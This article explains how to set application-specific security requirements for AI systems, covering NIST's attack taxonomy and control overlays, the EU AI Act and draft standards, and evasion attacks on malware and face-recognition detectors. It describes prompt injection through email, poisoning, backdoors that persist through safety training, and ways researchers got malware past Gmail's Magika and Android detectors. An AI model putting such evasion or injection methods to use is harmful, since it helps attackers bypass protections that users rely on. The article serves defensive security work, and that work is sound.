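# Security requirements for AI systems that depend on the application

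## What is a security requirement for an AI system, and why does the application matter?

A security requirement for an AI system is a checkable statement of what the system must keep doing, or must never do, while someone tries to make it fail. All software needs such requirements, but AI systems need extra ones because a model that has learned its behaviour from data can go wrong even when its code has no bugs. An attacker can show it a misleading input or tamper with its training data. How much either attack matters depends on the product that uses the model.

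Suppose two firms license the same image classifier, which recognises road signs. One runs a web service where highway authorities upload street photographs and get back an inventory of their signs. The other builds cars and uses the classifier to help decide when to brake.

A hostile customer of a web service can alter any pixel of a photograph before uploading it, and can try again as often as the service allows. An attacker trying to fool a car's vision system usually can't alter the pixels and has to put something in front of the camera. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues drew this distinction in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) after studying deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to their internals. In many of those systems, an attacker would have needed stickers, printed patches or a projector, all of which take more skill or money than swapping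 an image file.

So the web service is the easier target, but a wrong label there does little harm. A crew drives out to repair a sign that isn't there, and a clerk corrects the entry. In the car, a missed stop sign can kill someone within seconds. The owner of the web service may worry more that a competitor could upload enough photographs to train a copy of the model on the service's answers.

The security an AI system needs depends on its application, so a demand for "a secure classifier" settles little. The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but engineers must still do most of the work of deciding what that means for a particular system. The standard taxonomy of attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 100-2. It does not recommend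 how much risk an organisation should accept, because this is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases".

### From a threat to a test

Setting a security requirement begins with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The attacker's knowledge can range from only the model's answers (a black-box attack) to its full architecture, parameters and training data (a white-box attack). Resources matter because few systems can keep out every attacker. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the old security principle of the work factor, under which the designer tries to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

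A threat model for the car might assume that the attacker has bought the same car and extracted its classifier, so he knows its parameters. He can print and mount anything the size of a road sign, but he cannot get into the software of the victim's car. He wants that car to drive through a junction where it should stop. The security requirement is that the car must still brake at the junction under those conditions. The web service faces paying customers who know nothing about the parameters but can upload 10,000 photographs a day. Its requirements might be that no customer can rebuild the model from its answers, and that one customer's uploads cannot worsen the labels that others receive.

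A mitigation is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Some are generic software controls that suit almost any IT system, such as access control, encryption, patching and logging. Others apply only to AI models, such as adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated images with their correct labels to the training set.

To find out whether the mitigations suffice, the firm needs a metric and an acceptance criterion. The metric is the quantity it measures. The acceptance criterion specifies the metric, the threshold and the confidence that a test must reach before the system may go into use. For example, the metric could be the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and the criterion could be a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A test of 300 independent staged attacks with no successes would meet this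 criterion, because if the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no successes would be at most 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. Such a test can't determine whether a 1% rate is tolerable at a road junction. The calculation also assumes that the staged attacks resemble future ones, but a real attacker has an incentive to study the defence and try something different. Testers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

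Software teams often fail to negotiate or validate security requirements properly. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a review of software development in general that found both faults to be frequent (46% and 40%, respectively). *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) traces some weaknesses of AI systems to the requirements stage, when practitioners fail to turn the problem into an accurate requirement and so build the wrong thing.

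### Attackers and accidents

Security concerns failures caused by an intelligent attacker, while safety concerns accidental ones. A crash caused by mud on a stop sign is a safety problem, but a crash that looks identical is a security problem if an attacker caused it by putting a sticker on the sign. Vassilev and colleagues cover only security, so they exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker.

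The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because their risks have to be measured differently. An accident rate is an average over the inputs that occur in ordinary use, and a classifier that misreads one natural photograph in a million may be safe enough. But a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of security, because an attacker searches for the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that gets past a classifier.

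A system's fallback for doubtful inputs has to serve both safety and security, because defenders often cannot tell whether a model has encountered something new or an attack, as Evtimov and colleagues point out. A car that slows down whenever its camera and map disagree handles both mud and an attacker's stickers. But attackers can also exploit the fallback. If the car stops for every apparent pedestrian, an attacker can stop it at will by projecting an image of one.

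### The parts of an AI system

An AI system has more parts than the model, and an attacker may get in through any of them. For the sign classifier, the data are the photographs and the labels people attached to them. The training pipeline is the code, libraries and machines that turn the data into a model, often starting from a pre-trained model that somebody else supplied. The model is the resulting file of numerical parameters, or weights, together with the code that runs it.

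When the system is in use, the input path delivers data to the model. In the car, this path consists of a lens, a sensor and software that crops and rescales each frame; on the web, it is an upload form. The model returns scores, and a decision rule turns them into a verdict. For example, the rule may treat an object as a stop sign once the score has exceeded 0.8 in three successive frames. A human reviewer may check doubtful verdicts. The highway authority can use one, but the car has at most a driver with a second or two to react. The actuator then carries out the decision. It may be a brake or, in a purely digital product, the program that writes to the database, sends the message or moves the money.

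An analysis at component level looks at one part alone, usually at the model's outputs for given inputs. An analysis at system level takes the whole product in its setting, with its sensors, other software, people and physical effects. An attack success rate means little until one knows to which level it belongs. If a sticker makes the classifier misread 90 of 100 photographs, the component-level rate is 90%. If the car with that classifier nevertheless brakes on 95 of 100 approaches to the sign, the system-level rate is 5%. (These figures are invented; only driving experiments can supply real ones.)

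The system does not always do better than the model. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. In one pattern, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models after it processed data outside the range in which they worked. Such a system can fail even when every component passes its own test.

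Researchers have mostly studied the components of AI systems. Of the 52 papers on security threats that Chen and Babar collected, 30 dealt with attacks on models, 15 with attacks on data and only 7 with attacks on systems. They found the papers by keyword search, before much of the work on language models that use tools was published, so the proportions may have changed. Appel found that several research groups describe the same gap, in which researchers secure models although practitioners run them as parts of larger systems.

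### Five attacks that need no bug

An AI-specific attack exploits how a model learns or responds to inputs. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks partly by the capability each requires, such as control over training data or permission to send queries. This part of the taxonomy is useful to designers because they can rule out an attack if the application actually denies the attacker the required capability.

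An evasion attack uses an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong output. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and much of the literature uses optimisation to find changes too small for a person to notice. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial web pages among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred images.

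Poisoning is tampering with training data or a pre-trained model so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can degrade the model's performance overall, or it can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model and works out its parameters or architecture from the answers. The attacker usually gets an imitation that performs about as well as the original. This is enough to compete with the owner, and to develop evasive inputs in private before using them on the real system.

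Training-data leakage occurs when a model's answers reveal information about the records it was trained on. An attacker may learn only that a person's record was in the training set, but if the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, that reveals the person's diagnosis. When prompted with a suitable opening phrase, language models sometimes output a memorised email address or phone number.

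In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against the intent of its user or operator. This works because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. A similar flaw allows SQL injection attacks on databases. For example, text in an email can make an assistant forward the user's messages to a stranger. NIST calls this form indirect prompt injection, and also counts a direct form, in which the user types the hostile instructions. The sign classifier takes no instructions, so neither firm needs a requirement against prompt injection.

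### What generic controls stop, and what gets past them

Appel reports that people who do not distinguish machine-learning security from general IT security can overestimate the established protections. Those protections control who may use a channel and what format they must use, but an AI-specific attack can meet both requirements.

Poisoning has happened this way in practice. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. No access control stopped them, because anyone may email a Gmail address. Attackers also taught the malware service VirusTotal to misclassify a family of ransomware by submitting similar samples through a popular sharing platform. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect these cases, note that all three systems kept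 learning from new material after release, and that poisoning is otherwise hard to carry out in the real world. Factories can be vulnerable in the same way, because operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings to follow the plant's natural drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector accept the real attack later. A web service that retrains on its customers' uploads should therefore worry much more about poisoning than a car maker with a closed dataset.

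Evasive inputs also get past input validation, another standard defence. A web form can strip out characters that a database would misinterpret, but there is nothing comparable to remove from a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the file has the right format, comes from the authorised camera and shows a real road. Evtimov and colleagues found that validity was "ill-defined" for many systems, and that the methods for keeping bad inputs away from models were less robust than the models themselves.

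Leakage and extraction attacks require only the query access that a paying customer has. Cryptographic methods can keep training data and parameters secret during training, but the finished model may still reveal some of both in its answers. Limiting the number of queries and flagging suspicious ones make these attacks harder, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around these defenses.

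The generic controls are still necessary. Access control and encryption can stop a thief from copying the weights directly. This also helps against evasion, because an attacker who has the weights can calculate how to change an input, while one without them generally needs many more queries. The web service can rely on this protection, but the car maker should rely on it much less because it sells a copy of the model with every car.

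Integrity checks catch altered files. Publishers of large image training sets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the images. If the publisher also supplies cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's contents, the developer can detect the swap. But a matching hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, so a record that was already poisoned will still match. Similarly, a digital signature on a pre-trained model will be valid even if the model already had a backdoor when it was signed. Researchers have found backdoors that persist through fine-tuning and even through safety training.

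Patching, the usual response to a newly discovered weakness, also works less well than usual for AI systems. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, other software relied on stored outputs from the old model, so engineers had to keep it running alongside the new one until enough new data had built up. As a result, models with known vulnerabilities often stayed in service for long periods.

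## How far do general control catalogues go?

Most organisations start from a catalogue of generic controls when they write their security requirements. One of the most widely used is NIST's SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must apply and many companies choose to. The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code, so AC-06 is the sixth control in the access-control family. A number in brackets, as in SA-11(02), marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control.

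Since 2025 NIST has been adapting this catalogue to AI, while European standards bodies have been drafting AI-specific measures to support the EU AI Act. Both efforts are meant to serve many applications, so they face the problem illustrated by the two firms that license the same sign classifier. A single list can include the attacks both firms should consider, but no single failure rate would be right for both.

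### Baselines and overlays

A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls from the catalogue. NIST offers three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation classifies its system by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. Under FIPS 199, the federal standard for this step, moderate impact can include significant harm to people but not death or life-threatening injury, so systems that could cause either belong in the high class.

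An overlay adapts the controls to a particular technology, mission or environment. It can add controls, reword them, set values that the catalogue leaves open (such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities) and explain how to apply a control in the new setting. Most overlays adjust a baseline, but according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, an overlay can stand on its own.

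NIST is planning overlays of its SP 800-53 controls for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies this approach on the grounds that AI systems depend on the IT infrastructure beneath them and that many organisations already have procedures for choosing and assessing these controls. NIST offers the overlays as a voluntary starting point.

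The most detailed piece so far is an annotated outline from January 2026 on predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify from historical data. NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline, so the overlay can concentrate on what AI adds. But this assumption excludes some of the systems that need the most protection. The car's braking system could kill someone, so it would fall in the high class, and its maker would have to start from a different baseline. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

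The overlay is built by mapping the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to SP 800-53 controls, noting which of these controls the moderate baseline already contains, and then tailoring the controls to two use cases.

One use case is predictive maintenance. A model reads sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and issues work orders, and the organisation updates the model based on which maintenance proved necessary. The other use case is screening job candidates. A model scans CVs, predicts which applicants will succeed and makes the initial selection, and the employer updates the model after interviews and hires. Each use case covers both on-premises models and models that a third party hosts in the cloud.

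Maintenance systems and CV-screening systems differ in who supplies the input. Maintenance data is proprietary, so an attacker has to reach the sensors or the network that connects them, whereas anyone can send in a CV. An applicant who pastes the job advertisement into a CV in white text, hoping the model will count the matching words, is using the channel exactly as the employer set it up.

### Three controls in the outline

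AC-06, least privilege, requires an organisation to give each user only the access the job needs. The moderate baseline already includes this control, and NIST explains what it means for predictive AI. Machines need limits as well as people, so an organisation should consider giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent its own identity. It should also restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The outline links the control to two attacks in the taxonomy, model poisoning (NISTAML.011) and data poisoning (NISTAML.013).

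Least privilege works well for the maintenance system, where it can, for example, keep a contractor's account from rewriting the historical sensor records. It does much less for the recruiter, because an applicant doesn't need an account to submit a manipulated CV. If the employer retrains the model on the CVs of people it interviewed, a manipulated CV that passed the screening enters the training data through the approved process.

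SA-11(02) requires developers to carry out threat modelling and vulnerability analyses. It is not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add it. NIST wants developers to keep their understanding of the threats current from development to deployment, and to track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools. The methods should be the same whether the organisation trains the model itself or buys it from a vendor. The attack IDs are 013 (data poisoning), 022 (evasion), 05 (supply-chain attacks) and 051 (model poisoning through the supply chain).

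In SP 800-53 itself, this enhancement has blanks for the impact of a failure, the environment of operation, the known or assumed threats, the acceptable level of risk and the acceptance criteria. These facts distinguish one application from another, but the outline contains no suggested values for them, even for its own two use cases. A firm that follows SA-11(02) must have a threat model, but it gets little help in deciding whether to plan for a casual attacker, such as an applicant, or a well-equipped one, such as a competitor with a laboratory.

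SA-15(01), on quality metrics, is also outside the moderate baseline. NIST explains that the metrics can include acceptable levels of trust and reliability for the training data and learning algorithms, which then serve as benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. The organisation can review the model against them periodically and should not deploy a model that fails to meet the "organization-defined quality metrics". The only attack ID listed is 022, evasion, although the explanation also covers training data, which is the target of poisoning attacks.

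This comes close to an acceptance criterion, but the organisation must supply the metric, the threshold and the confidence. Suppose two employers use AI to screen CVs. One measures how often a CV with hidden keywords reaches the interview stage, and permits one in a hundred. The other measures accuracy on last year's genuine applications, and accepts 80%. Both have defined a metric and met their threshold, so an auditor who checks only for that would pass both, even though the second employer hasn't tested how its system handles attacks.

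NIST could hardly set the number itself, because the consequences of an error vary even within predictive maintenance. A missed fault may stop a bottling line for an hour or destroy a turbine, and a false alarm may lead to anything from a short inspection to a shutdown. An attacker could want to cause either kind of error.

The outline's eight other worked examples follow the same pattern. NIST adds explanatory text to all 11 controls but does not change the wording of any requirement. For one control, vulnerability scanning, it also proposes a value for an open parameter. It recommends scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation again has to choose.

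The ID for evasion appears beside only four of the 11: impact analysis, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of information about threats. The text on real-time monitoring also mentions evasion, but the ID beside it is the one for model extraction. The four controls help an organisation study evasion, but none would block a crafted input. This may well change, since NIST calls its list incomplete and proposes nearly 50 further controls, including input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures.

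### NIST's timetable

NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory volume, NISTIR 8605, and the predictive AI volume, NISTIR 8605A, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the project, still expected the predictive AI draft that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The overlay for agents was to follow by early autumn, and final versions of the guidance by 2027.

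On 20 October NIST renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their wording. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), announces the change. It lists no draft of either volume and still offers the January outline for download.

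The taxonomy that the attack IDs come from is changing too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title, open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. If the final version renumbers the older attacks, NIST will have to revise the references in the overlay.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Recruitment is a high-risk use because a bad decision can deprive someone of a livelihood. Predictive maintenance is not high-risk, but using a model as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity is.

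Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

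The law names the attacks, which most general security rules do not, but it does not specify an attack success rate or how much an attacker knows. The terms "appropriate" and "relevant circumstances" leave both to the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave providers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

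### The draft standard prEN 18282

European technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into something an engineer can check. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, providers that follow the standard can presume they meet the part of the law it covers. In May 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted a draft standard on AI security, prEN 18282, for public enquiry. The draft applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can also use it. It may still change.

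The scope of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats the attacks and kinds of measure in Article 15(5) almost word for word. The document is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. It excludes conventional security for the underlying IT. NIST takes the opposite approach, starting from conventional controls and explaining how they apply to AI.

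The contents list, also available in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows the intended order of work. A provider begins with circumstances such as the operational context, the assets to protect and the conditions of deployment. For a CV screener, these would presumably include the fact that strangers supply the input. Vulnerabilities, threats and risks come next, with a subclause on which risks to accept. The provider then selects measures against each kind of attack, tests them and documents the result.

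The clause on testing has headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. One subclause covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and another covers acceptance criteria. The subclause on acceptance criteria shares a page with parts of neighbouring subclauses, so it can hardly contain a threshold for every kind of high-risk system. None of the annexes has a sector in its title.

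The introduction also gives providers some discretion. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, CEN-CENELEC would let the provider use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Both concessions are reasonable, since few defences against evasion work well in every setting, but they rely heavily on the provider's judgement and on whoever checks it.

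Even the definitions affect what a provider will test. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred images that Apruzzese and colleagues found don't obviously fit this definition. They would fit the draft's broader term, model evasion, which it defines as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A test plan based only on the narrower term could miss the methods that real attackers already use.

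### ETSI's baseline and ENISA's layers

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and other information technology, has produced a shorter and more general list, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of data and models, and include identifying and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, testing before release and monitoring the system's behaviour. A bank and a hospital could both adopt all 13, but each would still have to decide which test result is good enough.

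The *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, has three layers. The bottom layer covers ordinary security for the IT that hosts the AI, the middle layer covers measures specific to AI, and the top layer covers practices for a particular sector, such as health or energy. SP 800-53 mostly belongs in the bottom layer and prEN 18282 in the middle one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices would belong in the top layer, as would the rules for vehicles and industrial plants.

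### Common catalogues or sector rules?

Supporters of common catalogues can point out that the same attacks can work in different sectors. A patch that fools an image classifier may work on both a hospital scanner and a factory camera, so it would be wasteful for each regulator to define evasion separately. With a common catalogue, a supplier that sells one model to three industries can answer one set of questions, and buyers can compare the answers. NIST describes SP 800-53 as a "common technical foundation" for managing risk with methods similar to those for other software.

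A shared vocabulary also makes automation possible. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, has presented its index of attacks and mitigations as a way to help companies build compliance-checking products. Common rules also cover applications that have no specialised safety regulator. An employer that buys a CV screener, for example, is unlikely to deal with an equivalent of the agency that approves medical devices.

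The savings are plausible, particularly for an organisation that already applies SP 800-53, though NIST's outline and project pages include no estimate of them. A long general list also creates work, because somebody in each organisation has to read each control and decide whether it applies. For example, NIST proposes to add automatic voltage controls for power equipment, which have little to do with whether a model ranks the wrong applicant first.

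Comparability is the weaker claim. The two imaginary employers could give identical answers when asked whether they meet SA-15(01), and a buyer would learn only that both have metrics. To compare their security, the buyer would need to know that both had faced the same attacks, counted the same failures and used the same threshold. A common catalogue could standardise the attacks and the failures to count for a narrow class of systems, but the threshold depends on how much harm a failure does.

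Advocates of sector rules argue that a regulator that knows the product can specify which wrong outputs matter, how serious they are and how often they can be allowed to occur. Such a regulator can also consider the safeguards around the model, such as a doctor who reviews each scan or a relief valve that opens regardless of what the software does. A general catalogue can include human review or fail-safe procedures, but the people who write it can't know how much time a reviewer will have to check each output.

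Sector rules have their own weaknesses. Regulators may use different terms for the same attack, and a supplier to several industries may have to repeat similar tests. Knowing about accidents doesn't give a regulator good evidence about attackers, and putting a guessed threshold in a sector's rulebook doesn't make it more accurate. Rules that name particular attacks can become outdated before the regulator finishes revising them.

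NIST's practice suggests that the two approaches can work together. An earlier NIST overlay adapts SP 800-53 to industrial control systems at all three impact levels and adds guidance for those systems. NIST has also written manufacturing, finance and telecommunications profiles of its Cybersecurity Framework, a more general guide to managing security. These documents reuse the common controls or outcomes and adapt them to the people who operate the systems.

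The same division makes sense for AI. Definitions of attacks, the basic controls and much of the method for testing can be shared across sectors, because a separate version for each would add little. People who know the application should decide which harms to prevent and what rate of failure is acceptable. Nobody knows yet whether this division reduces successful attacks, because the AI overlays and prEN 18282 are unfinished and there is no record of their use. No sector rulebook sets acceptable failure rates for a product such as the CV screener, so the employer and its supplier will have to derive them from the possible harm to applicants and to the firm.

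## How does the application change the threat and the cost of an error?

An employer that has to set its own requirements for a CV screener needs to know which inputs an attacker can reach, what changes he can make to them, how much harm each kind of error does, how much time there is to react, how quickly the employer can change the system, and how often real attacks occur. Malware detection is a good application for studying these conditions because every malicious file comes from someone who wants it to evade detection.

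### Which inputs can the attacker reach?

Someone who emails malware writes the whole file and can send it to his own account to see whether it arrives. An intruder in a company's network controls less and can learn less about the defense. The company may run a network intrusion detection system, which watches traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker cannot see the parameters of the system's model, and that these systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The intruder can alter his own traffic, but he may not learn that it raised an alarm until somebody disconnects him.

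An open-source release can give the attacker much more, including the deployed model's parameters. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could work out on their own computers which bytes to change. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of their test files. This rate is for Magika alone, not for Gmail's whole malware detection system.

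With Google's permission, they also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They had to remove the .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika. The delivery shows that the attack can work at system level, but one file is not enough to estimate a success rate.

An attacker without the model's parameters may need more than the 1,000 queries mentioned earlier. Several papers report success rates above 95% within that many queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. A designer who uses the published figure in a threat model may therefore assume too strong an attacker.

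### Which changes leave the attack working?

An altered malware file has to run and still do its damage, but many experiments never produce a file. They only alter the list of numbers that the detector computes from one.

Suppose an Android malware detector represents each app as a row of ones and zeros, where a one means the app has some property, such as permission to send text messages. Changing the one for that permission to a zero may make the detector classify a malicious app as harmless. But malware that earns money by sending premium-rate messages needs the permission, so an attacker can't remove it without breaking the malware.

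*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty formally. The problem space contains real objects, such as apps, and the feature space contains the numbers that represent them. A mapping φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the classifier misclassify x + δ. A real attacker needs an object z′ with the features x + δ, and for software there is generally no way to invert φ to find one.

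The attacker has to edit the app and see what features result. An edit usually changes more features than he intended, because new code needs other code to support it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η. If the app's original features are x and the intended change is δ, the attacker ends up at x + δ + η. The side effects can help or hurt him, and he generally can't calculate them in advance.

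They identify four constraints on a problem-space attack:

- The attacker can make only certain changes. He may be able to add code to an app but not safely remove any.
- The object must keep its meaning or function, which for malware means its malicious behaviour.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive ordinary processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

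The importance of each constraint depends on the application. Nasr and colleagues note that nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment to see whether they look natural, so a file with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to the attacker as one with ten, provided it still works. The limit on visible changes that image researchers often impose is therefore mostly irrelevant to malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits on the features. The reverse doesn't hold unless the attacker can produce any feature change they want. So a feature-space test can help rule out an attack, but finding an attack that succeeds in feature space doesn't establish that anyone could carry it out.

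They then tried a real attack on Android malware detectors. They cut pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false, so the new code never ran. Every app they built evaded both a well-known classifier called DREBIN and a version hardened against evasion. Building an app took minutes on average. But this 100% success rate excludes apps on which their code-transplanting tool crashed, and they tested the finished apps only by installing and starting them on an emulator.

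*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this attack and others like it, and found that many of the altered apps fail to build or lose their original behaviour. For example, transplanting code to insert a single web address can also add an entire class of telephone functions. The paper concludes that earlier work overestimated attack success rates because it tested only whether apps installed and ran.

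Their own method makes smaller edits. It first discards any edit that stops the app from building, then keeps the ones that most reduce the detector's confidence that the app is malware. To check the result, they run the original and altered apps and compare the logs and the calls to Android functions. They use a physical phone because some malware behaves differently in an emulator. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, also runs each original and modified program five times, because two runs of the same malware can differ by chance.

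When Scano and colleagues altered apps, the number of commercial scanners on VirusTotal that flagged them fell by roughly half. That is a serious loss, but whether a given phone is still protected depends on which scanner it uses.

Attack success rates can differ greatly between the two spaces. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image. When they altered the pixels directly, with full knowledge of the model, the component-level attack success rate was 100%. When they instead altered the program, by rerouting some of its function calls through added instructions that do nothing, the rate averaged 13%.

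The 13% shouldn't be taken as typical of working files. The same method evaded another detector, MalConv, more than 90% of the time, and Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to their model's design. They also attacked only the most clear-cut cases, malware that all nine versions of their detector had caught. The two attacks also differ in what the attacker knows.

The results on defences are more useful for writing requirements. Training the detector on altered pixels gave no consistent protection against altered programs, and training it on altered programs left it completely open to altered pixels. A firm may therefore pay for robustness to changes no attacker can make and still have no protection against real attacks.

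Sometimes the constraint makes an attack only slightly harder. Nasr and colleagues had to change 5 bytes to fool Magika 90% of the time when they ignored whether a file would still open, and 13 when the file had to stay valid. The two tests used different sets of files, but the small difference makes sense because most common formats have room for comments or other data that no program uses.

### When the attacker may be the customer

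In card payments, a thief with stolen card details chooses the shop, the amount and the time, but not the cardholder's past spending, which the bank also feeds to its model. He could split a €900 purchase into three of €300, but that would increase the number of purchases that day, which is a side effect in the sense of Pierazzi and colleagues. He could avoid ever raising an alarm by buying only coffee, but he would gain little from the stolen card.

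The cardholder can also be the attacker. He orders a phone, receives it, and tells the bank he never bought it. His device, address and spending habits are genuine, so he doesn't need to craft an input to fool the model, and making the model robust to such inputs won't help. The bank needs other evidence, such as a signature on delivery, and its security requirements should cover how it handles disputes as well as the model's score.

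Face verification, which compares a person's face with a stored photograph, has a similar problem. A thief wants the system to accept him as someone else, while a customer whom a bank has banned may want it not to match him with his old photograph, so that he can open an account under a new name.

Pierazzi and colleagues analyse an attack on face recognition in which the attacker wears printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that misleads the model. The colours must be printable, the pattern must work when the head turns, and the frames should look enough like ordinary glasses for the wearer to have an excuse. The attack was not robust to certain lighting conditions or to changes in distance from the camera.

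All these limits apply at a staffed border gate. But someone opening a bank account on his phone at home can choose the lighting and the distance, and no guard is there to question his glasses. If he can also feed the app a prepared video in place of the camera's picture, he doesn't need to print anything. The bank's threat model therefore has to assume a much stronger attacker than the border agency's does.

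### What each error costs

A defence against evasion often makes a detector flag inputs of all kinds more readily, so it raises more false alarms. The harm from these false alarms depends on how many harmless inputs the system handles.

Consider a mail scanner that checks 10 million files a day, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a clinic that reads 200 scans a day, of which 5% show disease. Both models give a false alarm on 1% of harmless or healthy cases. A new defence would raise this to 3%. (All the figures are invented.)

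| | Mail scanner | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or healthy cases a day | 9,990,000 | 190 |
| False alarms at 1% | 99,900 | 1.9 |
| False alarms at 3% | 299,700 | 5.7 |
| Added by the defence | 199,800 | 3.8 |

If a doctor needs ten minutes to check each flagged scan, the defence adds 38 minutes of work a day at the clinic. At five minutes per file, the mail provider would need more than 2,000 extra analysts working eight-hour days. Even if the false-alarm rate were 1% and the defence caught every malicious file, only one alarm in 11 would be real.

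Li and colleagues tested their detectors at false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which they call typical for malware detection. Even the lowest rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day for this mail provider. If its analysts could handle 100 a day, it would need a rate of 0.001%. The clinic could use the published results as they are, but the mail provider could learn little from results at 1% about how much malware a detector catches at 0.001%.

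The number of alarms isn't the whole cost, however. A defence pays for itself if

A × s × H > B × r × C

where A is the number of attacks, s is the additional share of them that the defence stops, and H is the harm each would have done. On the other side, B is the number of harmless inputs, r is the rise in the false-alarm rate, and C is the cost of one false alarm.

Suppose the mail provider automates its checks and a false alarm costs it only €1 in delays and complaints. The defence then costs €199,800 a day. If it stops an extra 5% of the 10,000 malicious files, it is worth that cost only if those 500 files would have caused an average of about €400 of harm each.

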